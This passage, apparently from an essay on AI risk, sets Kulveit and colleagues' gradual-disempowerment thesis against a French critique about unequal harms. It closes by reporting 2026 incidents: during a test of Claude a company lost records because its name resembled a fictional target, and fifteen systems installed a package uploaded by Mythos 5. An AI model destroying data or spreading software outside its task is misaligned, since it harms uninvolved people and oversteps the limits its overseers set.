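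The French objection applies in full to the period before any extinction. In the scenario of gradual disempowerment, wage earners lose their bargaining power first, while shareholders may prosper for a long time. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge the worry that AI will concentrate power in a small group, but they focus on the possibility that power passes entirely from humans to AI systems. A critic like Cravatte would ask which humans held that power in the first place. Numerama's *L'IA pourrait-elle vraiment provoquer la disparition de l'humanité ?* (2026) suggests that AI's most credible danger may lie in unemployment, disinformation and social division, all of which would affect some people more than others.

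The incidents of 2026 already harmed people who had not agreed to take part in a test of Claude. One company lost records because its name resembled that of a fictional target, and fifteen systems installed the package that Mythos 5 had uploaded.
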